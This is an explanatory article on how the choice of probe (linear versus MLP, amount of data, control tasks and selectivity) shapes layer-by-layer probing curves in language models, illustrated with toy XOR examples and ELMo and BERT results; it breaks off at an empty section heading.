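# How the choice of probe shapes layer-by-layer probing curves: probe capacity, control tasks, selectivity and description length

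## Layerwise probing curves and the boundaries read from them

A probe is a small classifier trained to recover some property of the input from a neural network's internal vectors. A probing curve plots the probe's accuracy, or a similar score, against the layer the vectors come from. Since about 2016, researchers have used these curves to argue that networks work in stages. For example, a language model might process grammar in its lower layers and meaning in higher ones. A boundary is a layer where a stage supposedly begins or ends. Because the probe is itself a trained model, the shape of the curve and the location of the boundary depend on the probe as well as on the network.

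### Layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into words or fragments of words and looks up a vector for each, a list of anywhere from hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. This first vector, the embedding, is the same wherever the word occurs. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from the vectors at other positions, and a feed-forward block then transforms each vector on its own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "bat", whose vector might start with features of both sport and animals and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

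Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to the old one. If a and m stand for the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts, the vector at layer n, leaving normalisation steps aside, is

hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

where h₀ is the embedding. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the computation out in this way, following Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who treat the running sum, the residual stream, as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Two things follow for probing curves. Neighbouring points on a curve come from vectors that differ by a single layer's additions. And whatever one layer writes into the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, as Elhage and colleagues point out, so a curve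 that climbs and then stays level is roughly what the architecture would lead one to expect, whether or not the later layers do anything with the property.

### One probing experiment, step by step

The usual example is part-of-speech tagging, the labelling of each word as a singular noun, a base-form verb, an adjective and so on. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ran it on the Penn Treebank, a body of annotated English text with 45 such tags and 39,832 training sentences. Here two terms need care. A word type is a distinct word form, and a token is one occurrence of it, so "the dog chased the cat" has five tokens and four types. Tags belong to tokens: "play" is a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next. (Where a transformer splits a word into fragments, the experimenter pools the fragments' vectors or picks one to stand for the word.)

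The experimenter freezes the weights of a trained network, because training them on the tags would change the vectors being measured. The experimenter then runs every sentence through the network and saves each token's vector at each layer. This gives one dataset per layer, with the same tokens and tags but different vectors. On each dataset, the experimenter trains a new probe, which takes one vector at a time and outputs a probability for every tag. Training adjusts the probe's weights to raise the probability of the correct tag. Each probe then tags sentences that were not used to train it, and its accuracy on them becomes one point on the curve. A 24-layer network gives 25 points, counting the embedding as layer 0.

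A second common task is dependency edge prediction, in which the probe must find each word's grammatical parent. In "the dog barked", the parent of "dog" is "barked". The probe takes the vectors of the whole sentence and picks the parent's position, so it has to relate two words, whereas tagging involves only one.

That leaves the form of the probe. A linear probe computes

softmax(Ah + b)

where h is the token's vector, A is a matrix with one row per tag, b is a list of offsets, and softmax turns the 45 resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. Each tag's score is a weighted sum of the coordinates of h. For a vector of 1,024 numbers, A has 45 × 1,024 = 46,080 weights and b has 45, which makes 46,125 parameters.

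An MLP probe (for multilayer perceptron) puts a hidden layer in between:

softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h))

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. With 1,000 hidden units, a common choice in the early literature, W₁ has 1,024,000 weights and W₂ has 45,000. Adding the 1,045 offsets, which the formula omits, brings the total to 1,070,045 parameters, about 23 times as many as in the linear probe.

The hidden layer also lets the probe learn more kinds of rules. Suppose a word is a noun exactly when two coordinates of its vector, x and y, have the same sign. No weighted sum of coordinates captures that rule. Four hidden units are enough, because x and y have the same sign exactly when |x + y| is larger than |x − y|, and each absolute value takes two ReLUs. If a network encoded nouns this way, an MLP probe could find nouns that a linear probe would miss.

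### What people read from a curve

The idea that language models represent syntax in lower layers and meaning in higher ones owes much to ELMo, a recurrent model introduced in *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018). ELMo processes a sentence word by word in both directions, and has two contextual layers above a word layer that depends only on spelling. Each contextual layer represents a token with 1,024 numbers, 512 per direction. A linear classifier tagged the part of speech correctly for 97.3 percent of tokens from the first contextual layer and 96.8 percent from the second. The second layer did better on word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which dictionary sense a word has in its sentence, with an F1 score (a blend of precision and recall) of 69.0 against 67.4 for the first. Peters and colleagues concluded that the lower layer represents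 syntax better and the upper layer represents semantics better.

Two points per curve and a difference of half a percentage point in tagging accuracy are weak evidence for that conclusion. The two curves also come from different probes. Peters and colleagues trained a linear classifier for the tags, but for the senses they used a nearest-neighbour rule, which assigns a word the sense whose average training vector is closest.

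*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a transformer with more layers to probe, 12 or 24 in its standard versions. The model's vectors draw on the words to both the left and the right, and it is trained chiefly to fill in words blanked out of the text. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) used it to make the field's best-known staging claim, that the model goes through the steps of a traditional language-processing system in order, from parts of speech to coreference. BERT has remained a major source of evidence. For *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers, up to July 2025, and found that BERT and its variants supplied 58 percent of the results. They also spell out the inference behind probing, that if a classifier can recover parts of speech from a given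 layer, then that layer encodes them. A staging claim requires a further inference, from where a property is easiest to recover to where the network works it out.

Researchers still infer how current models form representations from the shape of a probing curve, most often from a rise that levels off. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorts prompts by the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scale of mental difficulty. Linear probes already beat the chance rate of 16.7 percent at the earliest layers, because certain words give away the level. Their accuracy then improves with depth and holds steady, and the paper infers that the network refines its representation of difficulty across layers. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) probes for an emotion and the factors that make it up. Accuracy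 fluctuates in the early layers, climbs in the middle and settles near 100 percent, and the paper names the middle layers as the "main stage" at which the representations form.

A plateau near 100 percent may not mark a real boundary, because the curve has no room left to show further change. A high starting point also limits what a curve can show. Tenney and colleagues report that 89 percent of part-of-speech tags are already correct at BERT's layer 0, before any context has entered the vectors, so later layers can add at most 11 points.

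The case for stages is much stronger when the experimenter knows the right answer in advance. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) studies small transformers on data with known hidden variables. Linear probes for these variables reach their ceiling by the middle layer in networks of 6 and 12 layers. In a three-layer network matched to a three-level problem, a probe after layer k reaches the lowest loss theoretically possible for stage k. The boundary is therefore supported by a mathematical optimum as well as by the shape of the curve, but nobody has such an optimum for English grammar.

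Other curves peak and then fall. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a 2024 study by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, who trained linear probes to separate true from false statements in Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer model. The middle layers were the most predictive, and a classifier on layer 12 reached 94 percent. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that the model determines the truth of a statement in its early to middle steps. They are more cautious about the later fall, which could mean either that the information is lost or that it remains in a form a linear classifier can no longer separate. A linear probe's curve looks the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the upper layers still hold the information.

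A decline in a probing curve can also disappear when the method changes. In earlier work on BERT, probes recovered syntactic trees best from the middle layers and less well from the layers above. *Derivational Probing* (2025) finds the same rise to the middle layers but no decline after it. The paper attributes the difference to its probe for layer n, which uses a weighted average of all layers from 0 to n, while the earlier probes used layer n alone. This average can keep drawing on the middle layers even when the top ones are less useful.

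*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that performance on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity improves up to the middle layers, dips, and recovers near the top. The paper suggests that the dip reflects a phase in which the network suppresses surface form before it has fully organised meaning. The dip doesn't appear on two other tasks: performance on reranking is flat across layers, and performance on clustering rises noisily. If the dip does reflect a phase of processing, only some tasks reveal it.

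These readings concern what a probe can decode, but probe accuracy does not show whether the network uses that information to produce its output. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews experiments with mixed results on this question. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's vectors, and the model then did better on examples that test subject-verb agreement, which suggests that it was using what the probe had found. Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as part of speech from the vectors and found that removing an easily decoded property could do little harm to the model's predictions. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested 32 open-weight transformers and found that the syntactic features recovered by probes did not predict how well the models did on tests of grammar.

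*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) gives a starker example. It uses probes to classify problems as deductive, inductive or abductive. Their accuracy rises from near chance in the early layers to 100 percent at layer 32, a curve that would usually be read as evidence of processing stages. But the format of the problems explained all of the separation, and interventions on the vectors showed no functional link to the model's reasoning.

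### Thermometer or craftsperson

Alain and Bengio (2016) brought the layer-by-layer method to image recognition in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They suggested thinking of probes as thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes' error fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last block they measured, and it rarely rose along the way. The falling error means that the network puts information about the image into a form that a linear classifier can use. It doesn't mean that information accumulates, because a layer can hold no more information about the image than the layer that feeds it. A single token's vector in a transformer can gain information, however, because attention can bring it in from other positions. Alain and Bengio also warned that a probe with too many inputs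 might overfit, in which case its readings would be meaningless.

Hewitt and Liang argued that a probe's accuracy depends on what the probe can learn as well as on the representation. A powerful enough probe with enough data can learn almost any task from vectors that merely preserve the input, so they devised control tasks, which assign random labels to words, to gauge how much of a score comes from the probe's own learning. Their ELMo results show both influences. From the first contextual layer to the second, tagging accuracy drops by 0.6 points with a linear probe (97.2 to 96.6) but by 0.3 with an MLP probe (97.3 to 97.0), even though the network, layers and sentences are the same.

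Probes of different complexity may order the layers similarly. Belinkov cites a few studies in which more complex probes scored higher but showed similar relative trends, though he calls the evidence somewhat anecdotal. Even so, the probes can give different boundaries. A boundary of the "main stage" kind depends on where a curve flattens, and two curves can rank every layer identically but flatten at different depths.

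## Why the power of the probe changes the shape of the curve

A probing curve shows how much a probe extracts from each layer, which can be much less than the layer contains. A stronger probe may extract much more at one layer and no more at another, so it can change the curve's shape as well as its height. If a probe could extract everything, most curves would have no stages. This follows from a theorem of information theory.

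### The data-processing inequality

The mutual information between a label Y and a representation R is the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

H(Y), the entropy of the label Y, measures how unpredictable the label is, in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy. H(Y | R) is the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows the representation R. This definition sets no limit on the computation used to predict Y from R.

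The data-processing inequality states that processing can't raise mutual information. If a network computes R′ from R and from nothing else, then

I(Y; R′) ≤ I(Y; R)

A transformer computes each layer's vectors from those of the layer before, so the full set of token vectors at a later layer can't hold more information about a label than the full set at an earlier layer. A probe of unlimited power, given all the tokens and unlimited training data, would therefore produce a curve that never rises.

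The curve shouldn't fall either. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) assume that BERT never gives the same vector to two different tokens in context. One could then, in principle, recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors hold exactly as much information about any label as the sentence does. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved the equivalent assumption for models that read from left to right. For almost all settings of a model's weights, different prompts give different vectors at the last token, and training preserves this. In about 5 billion comparisons between prompts, they also found no two with the same last-token vector at any layer.

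Most probes see one token at a time, however, and the inequality doesn't cover a single token's vector, which can gain information through attention. Pimentel and colleagues compare "love is blind" with "greed can blind love". "Love" is the subject of the first sentence and the object of the second, but its embedding is the same in both, so no probe can distinguish the two roles from the embedding alone. After attention adds information from the neighbouring words, a probe may be able to. But in a left-to-right model, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so "love" in "love is blind" gains no information from "is blind" at any layer.

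This kind of gain may happen almost entirely at the start. If, after the first layer, a token's vector identifies all the text available to that token, its mutual information with a label rises once, between layer 0 and layer 1, and then stays level. The collision tests suggest this is roughly true of left-to-right models, though the differences between vectors can be tiny. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors for the closest pair of prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues found were 0.001 apart after the first layer. A probe would need to be extremely precise to use such a difference.

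### A boundary that only the weaker probe finds

A toy two-layer network shows how the choice of probe can create or remove a boundary. Layer 0 holds two bits, a and b, each set by a fair coin toss. Layer 1 holds a, b and a third bit, a XOR b, which is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they match. The label is also a XOR b.

At layer 0, a linear probe computes a score

s(a, b) = ua + vb + k

and predicts 1 if the score is positive. To be right every time, it needs positive scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and scores of zero or less for (0, 0) and (1, 1). But

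s(0, 1) + s(1, 0) = u + v + 2k = s(0, 0) + s(1, 1)

and the same sum can't be both positive and at most zero. The probe must therefore get at least one of the four cases wrong, which limits it to 75 percent. It can reach that limit by predicting 1 whenever at least one bit is 1, a rule that fails only for (1, 1). At layer 1, the probe can simply read off the third bit and score 100 percent.

An MLP probe with two ReLU units scores 100 percent at both layers. It computes

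ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

which equals 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. So the linear probe finds a boundary between the layers and the MLP finds none.

The linear probe's boundary reflects a real change in the network, which computes the XOR at layer 1. The MLP probe doesn't show this change because it can compute the XOR itself. But the information about the label is already present at layer 0, since the label's mutual information with the representation is one bit at both layers.

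### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a quantity that captures the difference between the two probes. They start with a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains given R is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve:

H_V(Y | R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Y | R)]

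Here f(Y | R) is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label, and "inf" means the lowest value that the family reaches or approaches. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | R)

In the toy network, H_V(Y | ∅) is one bit for either family, because without any input both labels are equally likely. At layer 0, the best linear probe by this measure gives each label a probability of one half in all four cases. Fitting one case better would raise the loss on the others by more than it lowered the loss on that case. The remaining uncertainty is therefore still one bit, and the usable information is zero. A probe trained to minimise this loss also won't reliably find the rule that scores 75 percent. At layer 1, the probe's weight on the third bit can grow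 without limit, and the loss approaches zero.

| Probe | Best accuracy, layer 0 | Best accuracy, layer 1 | Usable information, layer 0 | Usable information, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 75% | 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| MLP with two ReLU units | 100% | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Usable information can rise with depth because computation can make a label easier for the probe family to extract. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, since unlimited computation could break the code. A realistic reader gets almost no usable information from the encrypted text, and decrypting it creates some. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the processing makes existing information more usable without adding any.

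If the family V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. Enlarging V can raise usable information but never lower it, so mutual information is a ceiling that every probe's curve approaches as the probe grows stronger. If mutual information is the same at every layer, the curve's shape depends entirely on how much the probe fails to extract at each one. A stronger probe can then flatten the curve, because layers far below the ceiling may gain a lot while layers close to it have little left to gain.

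*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) shows this on real models. It estimates that an English sentence carries about 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree, and it plots this ceiling as a flat line because, in theory, the ceiling is the same at every layer. The paper's probe has the same form as a transformer's attention head. It extracts the most information in the middle of the network, with peaks of 28.0 bits in layer 7 of BERT and 25.5 bits in layer 9 of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. These peaks show where an attention head can extract syntax most easily, not where the network holds the most syntax, because on this account every layer holds the same amount.

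### Probes that are too weak

A weak probe can also flatten a curve. Suppose a and b belong to two different tokens and the label is their XOR. At layer 0, the vector holds only a. At layer 1, attention has added b, but the network never computes the XOR. Information about the label has risen from zero to one bit. An MLP probe shows the full rise, while a linear probe shows zero usable bits at both layers. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a representation encodes a label in a highly nonlinear form and so has high total information but little usable information.

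If we add a layer 2 that computes the XOR, the linear probe's curve is 0, 0, 1 bits and the MLP's is 0, 1, 1. Each curve has one boundary, but the boundaries are a layer apart because the MLP detects the arrival of the second bit, while the linear probe detects the later step that combines the two bits. Someone who ran only one of the probes could not tell which of these events the boundary marked.

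A flat linear curve near chance is therefore as ambiguous as a falling one, because the probe may be unable to read the network's encoding. Linear probes seemed at first to have this problem with a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Nonlinear probes can also be too weak. Pimentel and colleagues' 2022 paper includes a restricted version of the attention probe, based on earlier probes for syntax, which must use the same matrix for both of the words it compares. It extracts at most 23 bits from English sentences, while the unrestricted version extracts at most 28. Anyone relying on the restricted probe would underestimate how much syntax is available to an attention head.

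### Power also depends on the amount of data

So far the probes have had unlimited training data. With a limited supply, a probe may belong to a powerful family and still fail to find the best member of it. Xu and colleagues put a bound on the resulting error. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the usable information measured on N examples differs from the true value by no more than

4ℜ_N + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

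B bounds the size of the predictors' log-probabilities. ℜ_N is the family's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well its members can fit pure noise on N examples. Both terms typically shrink as 1/√N, but the first is larger for a richer family. An MLP probe can therefore reach a higher score than a linear probe, but it needs more examples before its score can be trusted.

Probes also need more data on some layers than on others. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a larger version of the XOR problem. The label indicates whether the number of ones in some fixed but unknown subset of d bits is odd or even. One representation contains a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong. A second contains the d raw bits. With few examples, the noisy copy does better, because a probe can use it immediately.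 Once the examples include d linearly independent ones, a suitable algorithm can work out the subset exactly, and the raw bits then give perfect predictions. The ranking of the two representations therefore reverses as the number of examples grows.

The same thing happens with ELMo. Whitney and colleagues trained part-of-speech probes on all three of its layers, using different amounts of data. With 461 examples, the probes' loss was 0.75 on layer 0 (the word layer), 0.74 on layer 1 and 0.87 on layer 2, so the first contextual layer barely improved on the word layer and the second was clearly the worst. With 474,838 examples, the losses were 0.17, 0.08 and 0.09. Both contextual layers now cut the loss by about half, an advantage that appears only when the probe has enough labels.

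When training data is very scarce, a rich representation can even hurt a probe's performance. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) trained probes on anything from a single example to a full annotated corpus. With few examples, the probes on BERT and similar models overfitted and did worse than a baseline that ignores the vectors and uses only label frequencies. Such overfitting can make a probe's estimate of mutual information negative, even though true mutual information can't be.

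### Should the probe be as strong as possible?

In their 2020 paper, Pimentel and colleagues argue that it should. If probing is an attempt to find out how much information a representation holds about a property, then the quantity to estimate is mutual information. Any probe q gives a lower bound on it:

I(Y; R) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y | R)

where H_q(Y | R) is the probe's average loss. The bound falls short by exactly the amount that the probe's predictions diverge from the true probabilities, so a better probe always gives a better estimate. To the worry that a powerful probe learns the task itself, Pimentel and colleagues reply that, in terms of information, learning the task is no different from finding the property in the representation.

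Pimentel and colleagues apply this to a result from Hewitt and Liang, who found that ELMo's second contextual layer did no better than its word layer at tagging when the probe was an MLP, though a linear probe showed a difference. Pimentel and colleagues take the linear result to show only that the contextual layer may make the information easier to reach.

They accept that if BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information as the sentence, a perfect probe measures a fact about language and reveals nothing about BERT. Their experiments also show that real probes are far from perfect, even though they trained 50 MLP probes for each estimate and kept the best. BERT's vectors should hold at least as much information about part of speech as fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. Yet the estimates for BERT were higher in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish the estimate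 was 0.13 bits lower. They attribute such shortfalls to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data, and call for a formal definition of how easily a probe can extract information.

The opposing view is that ease of extraction was the point of probing all along. Alain and Bengio illustrate it by printing the same photograph of a lion twice, once as an image and once as a page of raw computer code. The code contains more information, but only the image would help someone get away in time. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, make a similar argument against mutual information. A scheme that gives every possible sentence its own serial number has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors, but nobody would find the serial numbers as useful. They conclude that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing"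 and that a probe with a suitable loss estimates usable information. Choosing a family then amounts to stating a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. (Their paper also measures what a layer adds to a baseline.)

The two positions have different consequences for claims about stages. If probing should measure mutual information, a boundary can only mark a change in what a token's vector contains, and most of that change may take place at the first layer. A later rise is then a sign that the probe was too weak or had too few labels, which leaves almost no room for the claim that grammar emerges in the middle layers. That claim can be true if probing should measure ease of extraction, but it is incomplete without a specific probe and amount of data. For example, "a linear probe can read part of speech by layer 3" is a meaningful statement, and finding that an MLP can do so at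 layer 1 doesn't refute it.

Ease of extraction is harder to define than mutual information, but it is the better basis for studying stages because mutual information is nearly the same for every network. Pimentel and Cotterell accept that the analysis in the 2020 paper they co-wrote made sense only with unlimited data. They propose to measure ease by how much a probe can learn from a limited number of examples, and they regard a restriction to linear probes as arbitrary. Whitney and colleagues count the examples a probe needs to reach a chosen loss. To reach a tagging loss of 0.1, a probe needed about 238,000 examples on ELMo's first contextual layer and about 475,000 on its second, and on the word layer it didn't reach that loss even with the full dataset. Hewitt and colleagues don't consider the number of examples part of what a probe should measure, because they see training as a way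 to approximate the best probe in the family. Others compare layers across a range of probe sizes.

Pimentel and colleagues suggest in their 2022 paper that a probe should have the same form as the network component that reads the vectors, so theirs copies an attention head. By this rule, a linear probe suits the last layer, because the model's output step is linear up to the softmax, but there is no general reason to prefer one for the layers below. The rule makes the choice of probe family less arbitrary, but the resulting curve still shows only what a component could extract. Pimentel and colleagues found that none of BERT's actual attention heads computed weights that closely resembled syntax trees.

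### Unrestricted maps in causal methods

Many researchers now prefer methods that intervene on a network's vectors to methods that only read them, but the intervention methods face a version of the same problem. One of them, causal abstraction, tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The experimenter trains a map from the network's vectors to the algorithm's variables, replaces the part of a vector that stands for one variable with its counterpart from another input, and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can take any form, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that solves the task. One assumption is that each layer keeps different inputs distinct, as in the argument about BERT.

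They also trained a three-layer network to decide whether two pairs of items are both matched or both mismatched, which is XOR with the answer reversed. With linear maps, two of the three algorithms they tested fit much worse at the third layer than at the earlier ones, but with nonlinear maps, both fit almost perfectly at every layer. Nonlinear maps also scored above 80 percent on a version of the network with random weights, and 100 percent on untrained language models in a task about who gives something to whom.

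The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. The maps for the language task scored low when Sutter and colleagues tested them on people's names that hadn't appeared in training.

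## Control tasks and how much a probe can memorise

The learned maps that failed on unfamiliar names had probably memorised the names in their training data. A probe can do the same with words. "City" is almost always a noun, so a probe that can identify the word from its vector can tag it correctly by memorising its tag from training. The probe's accuracy then shows that the vector identifies the word, as the embedding already does, but not that the network represents parts of speech.

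Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* gives a toy example. A language has three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a network's representation doesn't distinguish R from S. If the representation does identify each word, a probe can memorise from its training labels which words are R and which are S. It then scores well on a distinction that the network doesn't make. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise in this way.

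### Building a control task

For tagging, the experimenter keeps the sentences, the vectors and the set of 45 tags, and changes only which tag goes with which word. Each word type gets one tag, drawn at random according to how often each tag occurs in the real data, so "dog" might get the tag for past-tense verbs. Every token of that type has the same tag in both the training and test sentences, so "play" has one tag whether it is used as a noun or a verb. The experimenter then trains a new probe of the same form, with the same settings, on these labels. Its accuracy on the test sentences is the control accuracy.

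Because the tags are random, no network can have learned them before the experimenter drew them. Because each type keeps its tag, the probe can learn them, as long as it can tell from a vector which word it has and can store a tag for that word. Selectivity compares the two tasks:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − control accuracy

A probe that scores 96 percent on the real tags and 70 percent on the random ones has a selectivity of 26 points. The method is still used, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which applies it to MasakhaPOS, a tagged dataset of African languages.

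Dependency edge prediction needs a different kind of random label, because the answer is a position in the sentence, and a fixed position such as 17 doesn't exist in a ten-word sentence. Hewitt and Liang instead give each word type one of three rules, with equal probability: the word attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. If "dog" gets the last-word rule, its parent is at position 3 in "the dog barked" and at position 5 in "the dog chased the cat". The resulting links don't form a grammatical tree, but the real task doesn't require one either, because it scores each word's parent separately.

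### The ceiling on control accuracy

Even a perfect memoriser can't get every random label right. Suppose that a test set has 1,000 tokens and that 950 of them belong to types that also occur in the training sentences. The memoriser labels all 950 correctly. It can't know the random tags of the other 50, so its best strategy is to guess the most common tag. If that guess is right 12 percent of the time, it gains another 6 tokens, and the ceiling is 95.6 percent. In general,

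ceiling = 1 − u(1 − g)

where u is the share of test tokens whose type never occurred in training and g is the accuracy of the best guess. Here that is 1 − 0.05 × 0.88 = 0.956. With the three dependency rules, g is about one third, and the ceiling rises to about 96.7 percent.

The real task has no such ceiling, because a word's spelling and context can indicate its tag even if the word was not in the probe's training data. A probe that memorises perfectly can therefore still have a small positive selectivity. In this example, a probe with 97.3 percent accuracy on the real tags would have a selectivity of at least 1.7 points.

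If the training and test sets have no types in common, u is 1 and the ceiling drops to the level of guessing. This happened in some of the tasks that Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* to study Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout their training. Those tasks concerned the frequencies of word pairs and triples, so a "type" was a whole pair or triple, and no type occurred in both sets. The control probes did worse than a constant guess, so their scores were negative, and subtracting them made selectivity higher than the score on the real task.

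*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how language models count letters, concludes that control tasks don't apply when none of the test words appear in the probe's training data, because memorising words can't help. That is right about whole words, but a probe might still memorise something about the fragments that test words share with training words. Keeping the training and test vocabularies separate is harder when the vectors depend on context. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) points out that any two sets of full sentences will have many words in common, and that testing only on unseen words skews the test towards rare ones.

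### Why each word type keeps one label

A simpler control would shuffle the labels token by token, so that "the" might be labelled a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) similarly used a random label for each image, and showed that standard image classifiers can learn such labels for the training set. They did no better than chance on new images, because the training labels were unrelated to the new ones.

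A control that gives each token its own random label would be useless for computing selectivity, because every probe, weak or strong, would score at chance on the test sentences. If chance is 12 percent, every probe on every layer loses the same 12 points and the ranking doesn't change. Training accuracy on these labels does measure capacity, which is the idea behind Rademacher complexity, but only the capacity to store individual examples. Labels fixed by word type measure the capacity to store facts about words. Those facts carry over to test sentences because the words recur, and a probe could use the same kind of memorising on the real task.

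Short descriptions of the method often omit this point. For instance, Barez and colleagues describe a control task as assigning random labels "to inputs", which fits either version.

Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build a control for properties of whole sentences, because sentences rarely recur. The experimenter has to find some other feature that a probe could exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used position in the reasoning. They copied vectors from runs in which a model reasoned step by step into runs in which it had to answer at once, and trained linear probes to predict which copies would lead to the right answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a vector's position.

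They ran two controls. In one, they gave all vectors at the same position one random label, as Hewitt and Liang do for each word type. In the other, they shuffled the real labels among the vectors at each position, which kept each position's success rate but broke the link between labels and individual questions. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 by chance. On layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on the real labels averaged 0.836 over 25 tasks, compared with 0.615 for one random label per position and 0.552 for labels shuffled within positions. Position therefore explains some of the real score, but far from all of it.

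### Selectivity on ELMo's first layer

Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo, using the Penn Treebank. For tagging, they compared a linear probe with MLP probes of one and two hidden layers. For dependency edges, the simplest was a bilinear probe, which scores each possible parent by combining the parent's vector and the word's vector through a single matrix. The default MLPs had 1,000 units in each hidden layer.

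Each cell below shows real accuracy minus control accuracy, which equals selectivity. The MLPs in the table have one hidden layer. "Dropout" means training randomly set 40 percent of the probe's inputs and hidden units to zero at each step. Hewitt and Liang picked the settings for the last column by hand to get both high accuracy and high selectivity.

| Task and probe | Default | Dropout | Hand-picked |
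|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 | 97.1 − 67.3 = 29.8 | 97.0 − 64.0 = 33.0 |
| Tagging, MLP | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 | 97.5 − 93.4 = 4.1 | 97.2 − 80.6 = 16.6 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 − 82.4 = 6.6 | 90.4 − 73.7 = 16.7 | 91.0 − 83.1 = 7.9 |
| Dependency edges, MLP | 92.3 − 93.0 = −0.7 | 93.8 − 93.1 = 0.7 | 90.5 − 84.3 = 6.2 |

(The paper's text gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but its table shows that this figure belongs to the version with dropout.)

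On tagging, the default MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real labels and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP's small advantage on real tags may come from its greater expressivity rather than from revealing more about ELMo. This is less clear for dependency edges, where the MLP gains 3.3 points of accuracy on the real labels. A second hidden layer raises that accuracy further, to 93.9 percent, with a selectivity of 1.9. Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may miss some of ELMo's information about syntax, and that an MLP can be the right choice for finding it.

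The linear probe only computes weighted sums, but it has plenty of room to memorise, which helps explain its 71.2 percent on random tags. If 1,024 words have linearly independent vectors, a linear probe on 1,024 coordinates can give each of them any tag, and the thousand most common words make up well over half of ordinary English text. This is only a rough guide, since ELMo's vector for a word varies with its context.

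The MLP's negative selectivity on dependency edges means that it learned arbitrary rules for words more easily than English syntax. It doesn't mean that the MLP found parents by memorising, which would work poorly because a word's parent depends on the sentence. Linear probes can have negative selectivity too. Wang and colleagues found it at every checkpoint they tested in two Pythia models when they probed for a word's distance from its parent and its depth in the syntax tree. They explain that a linear probe can easily read a word's identity from the vectors, while the real labels depend more on syntactic context. Negative selectivity can therefore result from a hard task as well as from a powerful probe.

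### Limiting the probe's capacity

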